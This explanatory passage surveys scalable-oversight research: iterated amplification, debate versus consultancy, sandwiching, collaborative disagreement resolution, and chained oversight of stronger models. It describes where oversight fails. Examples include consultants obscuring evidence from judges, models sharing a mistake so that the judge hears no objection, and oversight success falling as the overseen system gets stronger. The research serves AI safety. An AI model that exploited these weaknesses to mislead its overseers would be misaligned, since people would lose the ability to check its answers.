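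*Splitting up the question* can also help. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a judge who cannot answer a hard question combines the answers to easier ones. A manager who cannot evaluate a plan for a new factory might have separate people check the building costs, the demand forecast and the permits. This can fail when the judgement depends on the work as a whole. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer found many of the individual faults but did not convey which ones ruined the paper.

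In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. A judge who could not solve the problem may still be able to settle a dispute about one step. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges did better with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate would have a reason to point out.

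To test any such method, researchers need questions that the judges cannot answer but experts can. They call this design *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use the method and that of the experts who check the results. Bowman and colleagues used it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and found that people working with an unreliable chat assistant answered questions substantially better than either did alone.

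Many debate experiments create the difference in ability artificially, by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. This tests whether a judge can extract information from the debaters, but may not show whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that earlier results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information. The study kept the debater the same, varied the judges, and recorded what each judge believed before the debate. It found that people without expertise in the subject corrected their mistakes, but weaker AI judges did not.

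If this result holds more widely, developers cannot simply replace the human judge with a cheap model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It examines rewards produced through debate, where the judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it, and reports that weaker judges benefit. The two studies test different things, since a judge may give better rewards after reading a criticism yet be slow to abandon an answer it already believes.

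Debate may also overwhelm the judges who most need help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and tell the judge what they agree on. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. The comparison used only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method also depends on the models disagreeing when one is wrong. If they share a mistake, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest capable models increasingly do, they will agree immediately and the judge will hear no objection.

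*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), as summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared four contests between an overseer and a stronger system: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. At a given difference in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but the success rate fell in all four as the overseen system got stronger.

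A developer might keep each difference in ability small by having people oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four steps in a chain of four succeed only 66 per cent of the time. Sandwiching can measure each step as long as experts can tell who was right. Once a model surpasses the best experts, nobody can check the top step, and a developer would have to extrapolate from the lower ones.
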